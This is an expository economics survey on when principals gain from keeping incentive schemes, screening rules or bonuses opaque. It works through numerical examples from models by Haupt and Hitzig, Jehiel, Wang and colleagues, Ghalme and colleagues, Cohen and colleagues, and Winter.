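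Haupt and Hitzig prove that the value of opacity tends to zero as risk aversion grows without limit. They assume that an employee's utility from a payment x is 1 − exp(−ρx), where a higher ρ means stronger risk aversion. An employee with an even chance of 1/4 or 2 then values the gamble at no more than

1/4 + (ln 2)/ρ.

If ρ is 10, this is about 0.32. The firm could drop the gamble, openly promise everyone 0.32 and get the same effort. The bonus would be only 0.07 higher than before in the costly division and much lower in the cheap division. As ρ rises, the extra 0.07 and any advantage the vague announcement might have had both shrink towards zero.

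### Messages to drivers

Haupt and Hitzig apply the model to ride-hailing. Drivers wait on the outskirts of a city and are more likely to find a passenger the further they drive in. The platform can't verify this effort, so it pays per ride. Some drivers tend to work in busy periods and others in slow ones. The platform can tell each group what it will earn, or tell everyone the local average.

If the only difference is that busy rides bring in more money, V is convex and the platform should tell each kind of driver its own rate. If the only difference is that slack-period drivers cost the platform more, V is concave and the platform should keep its message vague. Slack-period drivers could cost more where a platform must pay for idle time, as in New York City.

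In practice, rides in busy periods may well both earn the platform more and be cheaper to pay for. The next table applies Haupt and Hitzig's formulas to this case. Half the drivers work in slack periods, when a ride earns the platform 1 and each dollar of pay costs it four times as much as in busy periods.

| Extra earnings from a busy ride | Platform's payoff, separate messages | Platform's payoff, one message | Drivers' average surplus, separate messages | Drivers' average surplus, one message |
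|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.577 | 0.609 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 10% | 0.637 | 0.655 | 0.450 | 0.438 |
| 20% | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.483 | 0.458 |
| 30% | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.517 | 0.479 |

A 30 percent difference in what rides earn is enough to reverse the case for vagueness, even though the costs of pay differ fourfold. In the 20 percent row, the platform could do very slightly better by sending the vague message to all the slack-period drivers and about half of the busy ones, and telling the remaining busy drivers their own rate. Identical drivers would then be treated differently. Haupt and Hitzig also analyse a rule that prevents this by requiring the principal to send the same message to agents with the same characteristic. The rule is nondiscriminatory in a narrow sense, because it covers what the principal tells similar agents but still lets the principal pay different kinds of agent differently.

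Haupt and Hitzig say that opacity raises drivers' welfare on average, though not for every driver. Their formulas support the claim about the average less well than the exception. When drivers differ only in what they cost to pay, sending one message leaves their average surplus unchanged. When busy rides also earn more, one message lowers the average unless the drivers whose rides earn more also cost more to pay, and only in that case can it raise the average. In the risk-neutral version of the bonus example, by contrast, average surplus rises from 1.06 to 2, but the costly division's surplus falls from 0.125 to −2.

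### Taking the description at face value

All of this requires agents to believe that the announced odds apply to them. Suppose employees in the main example learn that the bonus of 2 goes only to the cheap division. The costly division's effort falls to 0.5, the cheap division's rises to 1.41, and the firm earns 0.541, less than with separate announcements. No other choice of bonuses would beat separate announcements either, because once employees know how pay depends on their division, every scheme amounts to a separate contract for each division, and the best separate contracts are the original 1/3 and 4/3.

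A vague announcement can leave the firm worse off than separate announcements even if only some employees work out which bonus is theirs. With bonuses of 1/4 and 2, this happens if more than about 36 percent of the employees in each division work it out.

Haupt and Hitzig reply that employees have too many possible explanations to consider. Pay might depend on their division, their region, whether they deal with clients or whether they work from home. A driver may know that the platform uses a lot of data but be unable to list the factors or guess how each affects pay. On this view, an agent can do little better than take the announcement at face value.

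Haupt and Hitzig also show that their results don't require naive agents. The model is mathematically equivalent to one in which agents reason perfectly but don't know their own characteristic, and the principal commits to a policy for informing them about it. An employee who can't tell which kind they are is right to expect the average. This defense is weaker when agents can find out about themselves, and in both of the paper's applications they can find out a lot, since employees know which division they work in and drivers know when they drive.

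There is good evidence that workers can overlook an important feature of their pay for months. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, studied a warehouse that paid bonuses for beating a target speed. For some randomly chosen workers, working faster led to a tougher target later. According to the 2023 version of their paper, fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5 percent. In an experiment with 1,294 new hires, the actual slowdown was a statistically insignificant 0.1 percent. In a second experiment, which lasted ten months, it was only 1 percent. These workers cared about money, since their output had risen by 12.5 percent when the firm first introduced bonuses with fixed targets.

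The drawback was easier to notice under a simpler scheme. In online tasks with the same workforce, 44 percent of workers mentioned it when they described the best strategy under the simpler scheme, compared with 19 percent under a complex one. The 36 percent at which the vague bonus stops raising the principal's payoff lies between these figures, but the settings differ too much for more than a rough comparison.

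The warehouse workers also had a harder problem than Haupt and Hitzig's employees would, because they had to foresee how today's speed would affect a future target. An employee in the costly division only has to notice, after the first year, that all their immediate colleagues got the small bonus. Drivers see their own pay after every ride. Face-value beliefs are therefore plausible for newcomers and one-off bonuses, but much less plausible for people who have been paid under the same rule many times. Haupt and Hitzig suggest that platforms aim their messages especially at inexperienced drivers.

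### Hiding the circumstances from agents who reason correctly

Jehiel (2015), in *On Transparency in Organizations*, found a reason for silence that still holds once agents have experience. The principal conceals something about the job, not who gets which payment. The agent knows the principal's disclosure policy and draws the correct conclusions from what the principal does or doesn't say.

In the case Jehiel describes in *Transparency in organization*, the principal knows how difficult the task is and how well it can monitor the agent. In a small example, the agent earns 2 per unit of effort under good monitoring and 0.5 under poor monitoring. Effort e costs ½e² if the task is easy and e² if it is hard. All four combinations are equally likely, and the principal cares only about average effort.

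| Task | Monitoring | Effort if the agent knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Poor | 0.50 |
| Easy | Good | 2.00 |
| Hard | Poor | 0.25 |
| Hard | Good | 1.00 |

If the principal always tells the agent everything, average effort is 0.94. If it never says anything, the agent faces an average reward of 1.25 and an average cost of ¾e², and chooses effort of 0.83. The principal can do better than either by staying silent only when the task is easy and monitoring is poor, or when the task is hard and monitoring is good. The agent understands that silence means one of these two cases and again chooses 0.83. Effort in these two cases would have averaged 0.75 under full disclosure, so average effort over all four cases rises from 0.94 to 0.98. Jehiel also recommends revealing as little as possible in these two cases.

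Silence helps because effort responds less to news when the task is hard. Learning that the task is hard but well monitored would raise the agent's effort from 0.83 to 1, while learning that it is easy but poorly monitored would lower it to 0.5, a change twice as large.

Jehiel's general condition is that a fully informed agent would choose the same action in at least two different situations. Full transparency is then not the principal's best policy, except in special cases. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for an easy task and 2 for a hard one, and an informed agent chooses effort 1 in both. Telling the agent which task it is then makes no difference. But if the rewards are 0.9 and 2.2, informed effort is 0.9 and 1.1, and withholding which task it is raises average effort from 1 to 1.03. When the principal knows two things that vary continuously and the agent chooses a single level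 of effort, many pairs of situations lead to the same effort, and close to them are pairs for which withholding information helps. The condition therefore holds whenever the principal's information has more dimensions than the agent's action.

An early draft of *On transparency in organizations* concluded that some non-transparency is optimal in virtually all organisational arrangements of interest. That is too strong as practical advice, because the theorem shows that some secrecy would help but not how much. The gain in the last example is 3 percent, and to get it the principal must know exactly which situations to combine.

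Catonini and Stepanov (2022), in *A case for transparency in principal-agent relationships*, give conditions under which full disclosure is best even for a principal that could commit to any policy. Disclosure raises effort in some situations and lowers it in others. The outcome depends on the ratio of the principal's gain from a little more effort to the rate at which the agent's incentive fades as effort rises. Disclosure is best if this ratio is always higher where both effort and the incentive for further effort are higher. In the monitoring example, the ratio is 1 for an easy task and 1/2 for a hard one. The condition fails because the ratio is lower in the hard, well-monitored case, where informed effort is higher.

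In many standard models, the principal earns more when agents know how productive their effort is. Suppose the two sides split the output equally, effort e costs the agent ½e², and each unit of effort produces either 1 or 3 units of output with equal probability. Informed agents choose effort of 0.5 when productivity is low and 1.5 when it is high, so the principal earns 1.25 on average. Uninformed agents always choose 1, and the principal earns 1 on average. Average effort is the same in both cases, but informed agents work harder when effort produces more.

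In Haupt and Hitzig's model, extreme risk aversion removes the advantage of opacity, but Catonini and Stepanov show that risk aversion can make opacity advantageous when the uncertainty is about productivity. A very risk-averse agent who learns that effort is productive can reach a comfortable income with less work, and so works less when the principal would gain most from effort. If the principal is much less risk-averse, it may prefer not to tell the agent that effort is productive.

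Withholding information can also make it cheaper to stop agents from taking shortcuts. Suppose a success is worth 10 to the principal, and the agent can do the job properly at a cost of 2 and succeed 90 percent of the time. There are also two shortcuts, each costing 1. Only one works on any given day, and it succeeds 60 percent of the time. An agent who knows which one works needs a bonus of 3.33 per success to do the job properly, which leaves the principal with 6 on average. An agent who doesn't know would succeed only 30 percent of the time with either shortcut, so a bonus of 2.22 is enough and the principal keeps 7. The agent loses a rent of 1 but holds no false beliefs.

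*Transparency in Team Contracts* (2026) uses a similar construction to measure how much a principal who also sets the agent's pay can gain by keeping circumstances secret. The largest possible ratio of the principal's payoff under the best disclosure policy to its payoff under full disclosure grows in proportion to the number of actions open to the agent. Such secrecy is therefore potentially most valuable in jobs that offer many ways to shirk.

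## When does publishing a screening rule raise the principal's payoff?

Firms usually defend a secret screening rule by saying that applicants would game a published one. The Kenyan experiment gives this some support, since both of its rules predicted better when people couldn't see them. But a firm may also care what applicants do to qualify, and applicants who can't see the rule have to guess what to work on.

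### Hiring with a feature that anyone can fake

In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2023), Wang, Huang and colleagues study a firm that offers a fixed wage and wants to hire only productive workers. The firm can't observe ability, but it can observe causal features, such as relevant education, which make a worker more productive, and correlational features, which tend to go with ability but add nothing to output. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives wearing glasses as an example of a correlational feature, since able applicants might be more likely to wear them.

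A small version of this game shows how publication can help the firm. There are 100 applicants, half able and half weak. The job pays 10, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. After wages, an able recruit earns the firm 5 and a weak one loses it 10. A qualification raises the firm's payoff from either type of recruit by 2, and getting it costs an able applicant 4 and a weak one 12. Eighty percent of the able applicants wear glasses, compared with 20 percent of the weak ones.

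When the rule is hidden, applicants know that the firm uses some trait that is correlated with ability, but they don't know which, so nobody puts on glasses to impress it. If nobody has the qualification either, 40 of the 50 applicants with glasses are able and 10 are weak. On average, hiring one of them earns the firm 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, while hiring someone without glasses loses it 7. The firm therefore hires everyone with glasses and earns 100.

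An able applicant now has an 80 percent chance of getting the job. A qualification would cost them 4 and raise that chance to 100 percent at most, a gain worth 2. A weak applicant could gain at most 8 from a qualification that costs 12. So nobody gets one, and the firm's rule remains its best response.

Once the firm publishes the rule, every applicant wears glasses, so glasses reveal nothing about ability. Hiring at random would lose the firm 2.5 per person, so it hires only people with the qualification. Able applicants pay 4 for the qualification to get a job worth 10. Weak applicants would have to pay 12, so they don't get it. The firm hires all 50 able applicants and earns 50 × 7 = 350. Its payoff rises by 250, of which 150 comes from better selection and 100 from the recruits' education.

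The result depends on what the qualification costs an able applicant.

| Cost to an able applicant | Firm's profit, hidden rule | Firm's profit, published rule | Able applicant's payoff, hidden rule | Able applicant's payoff, published rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 100 | 350 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 | 100 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In the top row, the qualification costs so little that able applicants get it even when the rule is hidden, so publishing the rule changes nothing. In the bottom row, the qualification costs more than the job pays. Publishing the rule then destroys the firm's only useful signal without replacing it, so the firm stops hiring.

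Let w be the wage, c the cost of the qualification to an able applicant, and λ the share of able applicants who have the correlational feature. As long as weak applicants can't afford the qualification, publication makes able ones get it when

(1 − λ)w < c < w.

In the example, this means a cost between 2 and 10. The range is wider when the hidden signal is more accurate, because able applicants can then rely on it more. Publishing can raise the firm's payoff even if the signal is perfect. If all able applicants and no weak ones wore glasses, the firm would earn 250 by hiding the rule and 350 by publishing it, because its recruits would get educated only if the rule were published. Wang and colleagues likewise find that publication can benefit the firm when the hidden algorithm's predictive power comes largely from correlational features that cost very little to improve.

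### Why applicants often lose

The left-hand inequality is also the condition for able applicants to lose on average. Under the hidden rule, they could have paid for the qualification and guaranteed themselves the job, but they preferred to save the money and risk rejection. Publication leaves them only the option they had turned down, so their average payoff falls from 8 to 6. The weak applicants' payoff falls from 2 to 0 because the firm no longer hires them by mistake. The only applicants who gain are the ten able people without glasses, who had no chance of the job before.

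Publishing the rule can help applicants even when it hurts the firm. If a weak recruit cost the firm only 4, the average applicant would be worth hiring. There is then an equilibrium in which the firm publishes its rule, everybody puts on glasses, nobody gets the qualification and the firm hires all 100 people. Its profit is 50, compared with 160 under the hidden rule, but every applicant gets the full wage at no cost.

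Faking may be less common than the model assumes. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, eight studies of recruitment and evaluation, interviewees felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively when an algorithm evaluated them than when a person did. Transparency about the algorithm reduced both to near the level under a human evaluator. If people don't fake a feature just because they know about it, the feature keeps some of its value after publication, and able applicants have less need to invest. However, the studies concern behavior in interviews, which is much harder to change than whether someone wears glasses.

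### Publication as a substitute for commitment

The firm in the example could say nothing about glasses and announce that it will hire only qualified people. If applicants believed this, it would earn 350. But if they expect the firm to hire unqualified people with glasses anyway, they won't get the qualification, and the firm will then face 50 such people, who are worth 2 each on average. Publishing the whole rule removes the temptation to hire them by making glasses worthless as a signal.

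This remedy is necessary because the firm in the model can't commit. Wang and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, as in the inspection game without commitment, and interpret it as the point where a firm that keeps updating its algorithm settles. Most work on strategic classification instead uses a Stackelberg model, in which the firm commits first. Wang's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics* (2024), adds a Stackelberg version and extensions in which faking is costly, the firm chooses the wage, or applicants hold incorrect beliefs.

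Whether publishing a rule raises the firm's payoff can depend on whether the firm can commit to it. Suppose the qualification costs weak applicants 9 instead of 12. Without commitment, a firm that publishes its rule earns nothing, because weak applicants also get the qualification until hiring qualified people is no longer profitable. It would earn 100 by keeping the rule hidden. But if the firm can commit, it can announce that it will hire a random 90 percent of qualified applicants. A weak applicant would then expect to earn 9 from a qualification that costs 9, and so doesn't get it, while able applicants still find it worthwhile. The firm hires 45 able applicants and earns 315.

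The firm could earn even more by publishing only part of the rule. If it commits to requiring the qualification, keeps its interest in glasses secret and turns away one in eight qualified people who lack them, a weak applicant still has at most a 90 percent chance of being accepted. An able applicant has a 97.5 percent chance, and the firm earns 341.

The example also has a second equilibrium under the original hidden rule. If the firm expects every able applicant to be qualified, it will assume that anyone without a qualification is weak, even someone with glasses. Able applicants then have to get the qualification, so the firm earns 350 and publishing the rule would not raise its payoff. When a hidden rule has multiple equilibria, the first version, *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), selects the one that is best for applicants. That choice favours publication, because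 applicants invest least in that equilibrium.

Competition, which Wang and colleagues leave out of their model, may also make a firm hesitate to publish its rule. A separate chapter of Wang's dissertation covers lenders that can tell borrowers their chances of approval before they apply. Competition can weaken the incentive to do this, particularly when the lenders' algorithms are accurate. Sometimes one lender offers the service and its rival does not, because this difference softens the competition between them.

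### When applicants aim just short of the cut-off

Applicants in these examples hold correct beliefs about a hidden rule. In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, applicants instead estimate the rule from other people's results, and a small error can have large consequences.

For example, a lender might score applicants from 0 to 20, with scores spread evenly, and want to accept everyone whose true score is at least 8. Applicants can raise their score by up to 2 points if they think this will get them accepted, without becoming any better at repaying. The lender allows for this by setting the cut-off at 10. If it publishes the cut-off, it makes no mistakes, because everyone who starts between 8 and 10 moves up to 10 and passes, while those below 8 can't reach it.

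Now suppose the lender keeps the cut-off secret and applicants believe it is 9.9. People who start between 8 and 9.9 move up to 9.9 and fail. Those between 9.9 and 10 think they have already passed, so they stay where they are and also fail. Nobody who starts between 8 and 10 gets a loan, although the lender wanted to accept all of them.

Ghalme and colleagues describe this with two sets. The disagreement set contains the scores on which the true rule f and the applicants' estimate f̂ give different answers:

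S = {x : f(x) ≠ f̂(x)}.

The enlargement set contains the people whose result changes because they respond to the estimate. If Δ_f(x) is where someone with true score x moves when the rule is known, and Δ_f̂(x) is where the same person moves in response to the estimate, then

E = {x : f(Δ_f(x)) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))}.

| Cut-off applicants believe in | Disagreement set | Enlargement set | Applicants the lender wrongly rejects |
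|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 9.9 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 10% |
| 10 | None | None | 0% |
| 10.1 | 10 to 10.1 | 8 to 8.1 | 0.5% |

Underestimating the cut-off does far more damage than overestimating it. If the cut-off is 10, someone who aims for 9.9 makes almost all the effort needed to pass and gets nothing, while someone who aims for 10.1 passes with a little wasted effort. Overestimating makes people fail only when they wrongly conclude that the cut-off is beyond their reach.

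### When the price of opacity is positive

Everyone in the enlargement set would pass if the rule were public and fails when it is secret. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the reverse never happens, because anyone who reaches an acceptable score by guesswork could also have reached one by knowing the rule. Secrecy therefore never adds a wrongful acceptance. It can only turn some acceptances into rejections, which helps the lender if those people are unqualified and hurts it if they are qualified. The price of opacity, the lender's extra error from secrecy, is

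share of all applicants who are in E and qualified − share who are in E and unqualified.

In the 9.9 row, everyone in the enlargement set is qualified and the price is 10 percentage points. The price can also be negative. Suppose the lender mistakenly sets its cut-off at 9.5. If it publishes that cut-off, people from 7.5 upwards pass, and it wrongly accepts 2.5 percent of applicants. If it keeps the cut-off secret and applicants believe it is 10, those below 8 don't try and the rest aim for 10. The lender then makes no mistakes, so the price is −2.5 points. But if applicants believe the secret cut-off is 9.4, only those who start at 9.5 or above pass. The lender wrongly rejects 7.5 percent of applicants, and the price is +5 points.

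The price must be positive if the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges. Every unqualified person in the set is someone the published rule would wrongly accept, so more than half of the people in the set must be qualified. A lender can apply this test without knowing exactly who in the set is qualified, but it needs to know what applicants believe.

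More accurate estimates don't necessarily bring the price of opacity to zero. In one simulation, Ghalme and colleagues drew scores from a bell curve and let applicants learn a cut-off from other people's results. The estimates were nearly exact once applicants had seen about 30 cases, yet the price levelled off at roughly 30 percentage points. In a similar simulation, the price was near 35 points in about half the runs and zero in the other half, as one would expect if estimates fall just short of the cut-off about half the time. In a simulation that mixed two bell curves, the price stayed well below zero as applicants learned more.

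### Loan applicants who learn from others

Ghalme and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20,222 loan requests from the peer-to-peer lending site Prosper. The simulated lender judged each request by six features that borrowers can change, such as available credit, loan size and the number of credit inquiries. It built its rule to withstand gaming, using an existing method that assumes applicants know the rule. Each applicant instead responded to an estimate of the rule based on a random sample of other requests.

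When the lender published its rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule was on data that nobody had gamed (84 percent). When it kept the rule secret and applicants had seen only a few cases, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. The loss was as large as if applicants had not responded at all, because the lender had raised its standards to offset changes that qualified applicants failed to make. When each applicant had seen 4,096 cases, far more than any real borrower could collect from friends, secrecy still lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

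Qualified borrowers bore much of this loss. When samples were small, the secret rule denied loans to roughly half of those who would have received one under the published rule. In one of the cases that Ghalme and colleagues traced through Prosper's social network, a woman would have qualified without changing anything, but lenders had turned down all but one of her contacts. She drew the wrong lesson from their cases, changed her application and lost the loan.

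The loans were real, but the applicants' responses were simulated in a way that probably exaggerates the harm. Applicants in the main experiments treat their estimate as exact. Real borrowers who know they are guessing might leave a safety margin, such as aiming for 10.1 when the cut-off is 10, which would harm the lender much less. Applicants also count as qualified if Prosper's own system graded their loan B or better, so the experiment measures how well the lender reproduces that grade, not how well it predicts repayment.

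### Telling applicants part of the rule

A firm can also narrow down the possibilities without revealing the exact rule. A technology company might tell candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, and a lender might say that it ignores collateral. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) model applicants who share beliefs about how likely each possible rule is. The firm, which has already fixed its rule, announces a set of rules that must include the true one. Applicants drop every rule outside the set, keep the relative odds of the remaining rules, and decide how far to change their features.

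We can apply this to the lender that wants to accept everyone at 8 or above, this time with its cut-off fixed at 9. Applicants are willing to improve by up to 2 points if that makes acceptance certain, and by proportionally less for a smaller chance. They initially think the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 7 to 12.

| What the lender announces | Who passes | Applicants it misjudges |
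|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 and above | 5% |
| "The cut-off is 9" | 7 and above | 5% |
| "The cut-off is between 8.5 and 10" | 8 and above | 0% |

If the lender says nothing, the possible range is 5 points wide, so an extra point raises an applicant's chance by only 20 percentage points. That is worth 0.4 points of effort, less than the effort it takes, so nobody tries. The announced range is 1.5 points wide, so each extra point within it is worth more than the effort it takes. Anyone who tries will therefore go to 10, which is worthwhile only for people who start at 8 or above. The true statement has the same effect as a published cut-off of 10.

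A lender that was free to raise its cut-off to 10 could publish it and do equally well. Partial disclosure helps more when the firm can't raise its cut-off far enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, applicants with an initial score of at least 1.9 are qualified, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 1 point. Even if the firm publishes a cut-off of 2, the maximum score, everyone who starts above 1 can reach it, so the firm judges only 55 percent of applicants correctly.

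If applicants instead believe there is a 90 percent chance that the cut-off is 1.8 and a 10 percent chance that it is 2, the firm can get every decision right by leaving these beliefs unchanged. Unqualified applicants either aim for 1.8 or stay where they are. Going on to 2 adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of success, which justifies at most 0.1 points of effort, so only applicants who start above 1.9 would do it.

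This success depends on a mistaken belief, since applicants give 90 percent odds to a cut-off that the firm doesn't use. Applicants who kept seeing others fail at 1.8 would eventually change their minds. The firm must also know what applicants believe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even with this knowledge, finding the best set to announce is computationally hard when beliefs can take any form, but manageable when applicants consider every cut-off on a list equally likely.

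The right amount of disclosure also depends on which kind of mistake is worse for the principal. When applicants differ only in a score and the cut-off is no lower than the true standard, Cohen and colleagues show that full disclosure always minimises wrongful rejections, while saying nothing never causes more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure. In the table, the lender misjudges 5 percent of applicants under either policy, rejecting qualified people if it says nothing and accepting unqualified ones if it discloses fully. If a bad loan loses more than a good one earns, the lender should prefer to say nothing.

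### Applicants who follow last year's rule

Firms that screen people every year change their rules as they learn what works. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, ask how many mistakes a firm makes while it learns if applicants can see only its past rules. Universities that publish previous years' cut-offs put applicants in a similar position. In the paper's model, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by a number γ between 0 and 1, so a higher γ means a longer memory.

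Suppose a university has long admitted students based on a test and now switches to portfolios. Applicants come one at a time, and each can prepare for only one of the two. If the university announces the change, the next applicant prepares a portfolio. If it doesn't and γ is 0.9, the new rule has to apply for seven rounds before it outweighs the old one, so seven applicants prepare for the test. If γ is 0.99, 69 applicants do. Until applicants catch up, the university may misjudge good ones even if its new rule is perfect.

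Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rules can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. In other cases the factor is k, the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. The factor k arises because people who have to guess the rule may change their profile even when they can't pass, which leaves the firm with up to k possible starting profiles. Under a published rule, people who know they can't pass have no reason to change anything, so a firm that wrongly rejects them sees their true profile and can learn from it. The factor k also appears under a published rule if these people change their profile anyway.

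Their algorithm for firms that hide their rules limits the multiplier to roughly the product of the two factors. It keeps each rule in place until several mistakes have accumulated, which gives applicants time to adjust their beliefs to the rule. A firm choosing among a small number of rules can instead accept anyone whom at least one remaining rule would accept, and drop any rule that lets in someone unqualified. The number of mistakes is then at most proportional to the number of rules, however long applicants' memories are.

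These guarantees are for the least favourable sequence of applicants, so they don't show that a typical firm would make 10 or 100 times as many mistakes. Shao and colleagues also assume that the firm chooses its rules without randomising and that one of the available rules would judge everyone correctly if applicants responded to it. The second assumption favours publication, because a firm that has found the perfect rule can eliminate its mistakes by announcing it. The researchers in Kenya had no such rule, because phone use there was only weakly related to income even before anyone tried to game it.

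### Productive effort and predictable beliefs

Wang and colleagues' case for publication is strongest when the effort it causes is useful to the firm. In the hiring example where the qualification costs weak applicants 9 and the firm can't commit, publishing reduces the firm's profit from 100 to zero if the qualification adds 2 to a recruit's output. If it adds 4, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gets the qualification, the firm hires everyone and its profit rises to 150. The firm can no longer tell able applicants from weak ones, but the extra output more than makes up for this. Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher also needs to publish the rule to get useful effort, since students can't respond to weights that favour study if they don't know them.

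Effort that adds nothing to output can still help the firm select people. If the qualification in the original hiring example had no effect on output, publishing the rule would leave the firm with 250 instead of 350, still more than the 100 it earns from the hidden rule. But the firm would gain 150 while applicants lost 200, so its gain would come at their expense and some of their money would be wasted.

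In the models of Ghalme et al., Cohen et al. and Shao et al., the principal values only correct decisions, not applicants' effort itself. Publishing the rule helps because the firm then knows what applicants believe about it. A firm that could predict those beliefs would not need to publish. For example, if applicants always underestimate the cut-off by 0.1, the lender can secretly set it at 8. People just below 8 then aim for 7.9 and fail, while everyone at 8 or above passes without having to move up, so the lender makes no mistakes. Ghalme et al. prove more generally that a firm that knows how beliefs depend on its rule can learn a nearly optimal rule from enough data, though they consider such knowledge unrealistic.

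A lender that relies on secrecy in this way also risks a leak, whereas one that publishes a cut-off of 10 does not. If the true cut-off of 8 became known, everyone from 6 upwards could pass, and the lender would wrongly accept 10 percent of applicants.

How much a wrong prediction matters depends on the form of the decision. The Kenyan app paid people a little more or less for each action, so a slightly wrong guess changed the payment only slightly. With a cut-off, a small error can turn an acceptance into a rejection. Applicants' mistakes therefore matter less to a lender that uses secret data to adjust credit limits gradually than to one that uses the same data to approve or refuse loans.

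## Why does a published bonus scheme pay identical workers differently, and does private pay change that?

So far, agents have mostly had to predict what a rule would do to them. Members of a team also have to predict each other's effort, because one person's work may be wasted if a colleague shirks. Even a worker who doesn't care about fairness therefore has a reason to care about a colleague's bonus, since it helps predict whether the colleague will work.

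*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004) studies how a firm should pay such a team. Suppose three identical workers each have one task, and a project succeeds only if all three tasks do. Working costs a worker 1 and makes the task certain to succeed. A shirker's task succeeds half the time, so each shirker halves the project's chance of success. As in the basic model, the firm sees only whether the project succeeds, and it can pay bonuses but not impose fines.

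The smallest bonus that induces a worker to exert effort is again the cost of that effort divided by how much it raises the chance of success. In a team, that increase depends on what the worker's colleagues do.

| Colleagues who work | Chance of success if the worker shirks | Chance of success if the worker works | Contribution | Smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
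| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| None | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 8 |

A bonus of 2 each, or 6 in total, is enough if every worker expects the others to work. But a worker who expects both colleagues to shirk gains only 2 × 1/8 = 0.25 from an effort that costs 1, so everyone shirking is also an equilibrium. The firm can't be sure which equilibrium it will get. Winter's firm wants everyone working to be the only equilibrium, which economists call unique implementation.

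The cheapest published bonuses that achieve this are 8, 4 and 2, each raised very slightly to break ties. The worker offered 8 works whatever the others do. The worker offered 4 can see this, so expects one colleague to work and works too. The last worker expects both colleagues to work, so 2 is enough. The firm can't reduce the total below 14. If nobody gets at least 8, all three might shirk, and if only one person gets at least 4, the other two might shirk.

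If the published bonuses are equal, the firm has to pay each worker 8, or 24 in total, because all three might shirk under any smaller equal bonus. The cheaper, unequal scheme gives three workers with the same job and the same costs rents of 7, 3 and 1. These differences don't come from prejudice, and the firm could draw lots to decide who gets the top bonus.

### Complements, substitutes and tiny differences

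The hierarchy arises because the workers' efforts are complements, meaning each person's effort is worth more when others work. Let p(k) be the chance of success when k people work. The technology has increasing returns if the increase from one more person working, p(k + 1) − p(k), rises with k. In the example, it rises from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2. Winter proves that every optimal scheme pays each worker a different amount if and only if the technology has increasing returns.

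Reversing the order of the contributions removes the conflict. Suppose the first person to work adds 1/2 to the chance of success, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, so that the chance rises from 1/8 to 5/8, then 7/8, then 1. Efforts are now substitutes, so a worker contributes least when both colleagues work, and needs a bonus of 8 in that case. The firm must pay each worker at least 8 to make everyone working an equilibrium, and at that bonus each would work even if the others shirked. Equal pay costs nothing extra here, although the total of 24 is high.

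In a team of complements, trivial differences between people can have large effects on pay. In *Incentives and Discrimination* (2024), a lecture on the model, Winter gives the three workers effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The best published bonuses are then 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, so a cost advantage of a thousandth of one percent doubles the top worker's bonus. The firm saves a little by putting the person with the lowest cost at the top, because the top place pays eight times the cost of effort and the bottom place only twice.

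Slight differences between tasks have the same effect. If the three tasks succeed without effort with probabilities 0.5, 0.5001 and 0.5002, the bonuses are 7.995, 3.999 and 2.001.

Equal published bonuses can be the cheapest option in a team whose efforts are complements, but only if the workers differ by the right amount. Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023), in *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, calculate that amount. Suppose the three tasks succeed without effort with probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The first worker's effort then matters most, which makes that worker cheaper to motivate and offsets the disadvantage of not being able to count on the others' effort. The best bonuses are 4 each.

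The theory's main application is basketball. In the 2021–22 season, every player on the championship-winning NBA team received the same playoff bonus of $371,233, although players differ greatly in productivity. The spread of productivity that would make equal bonuses optimal closely matches the spread in the league's data. Equal bonuses are therefore compatible with the theory, but the match doesn't rule out simpler explanations, such as custom.

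### Hiding the order

Winter's hierarchy assumes that workers know each other's bonuses. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) let the firm make its offers privately, so each worker knows the scheme and their own bonus but not their colleagues' bonuses.

The firm can save money by keeping just one bonus secret. Suppose the third worker still gets 2, but the firm tosses a coin to decide whether the first worker gets 8 or 4, and tells only that worker the result. With 8, the first worker is certain to work. The second worker therefore knows there is at least a 50% chance that the first will work, and expects to contribute at least (1/8 + 1/4)/2 = 3/16. A bonus of 16/3, or about 5.33, is then enough to make the second worker work. Because the second works, the first will work even when offered 4. The average total falls from 14 to 6 + 5.33 + 2 = 13.33.

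The firm can go much further by hiding everybody's place in the order. Call a worker first, second or third according to whether they can count on none, one or two of their colleagues. A worker who thinks all three ranks equally likely expects to contribute

(1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2)/3 = 7/24.

The required bonus is 24/7, about 3.43, and the total is about 10.3.

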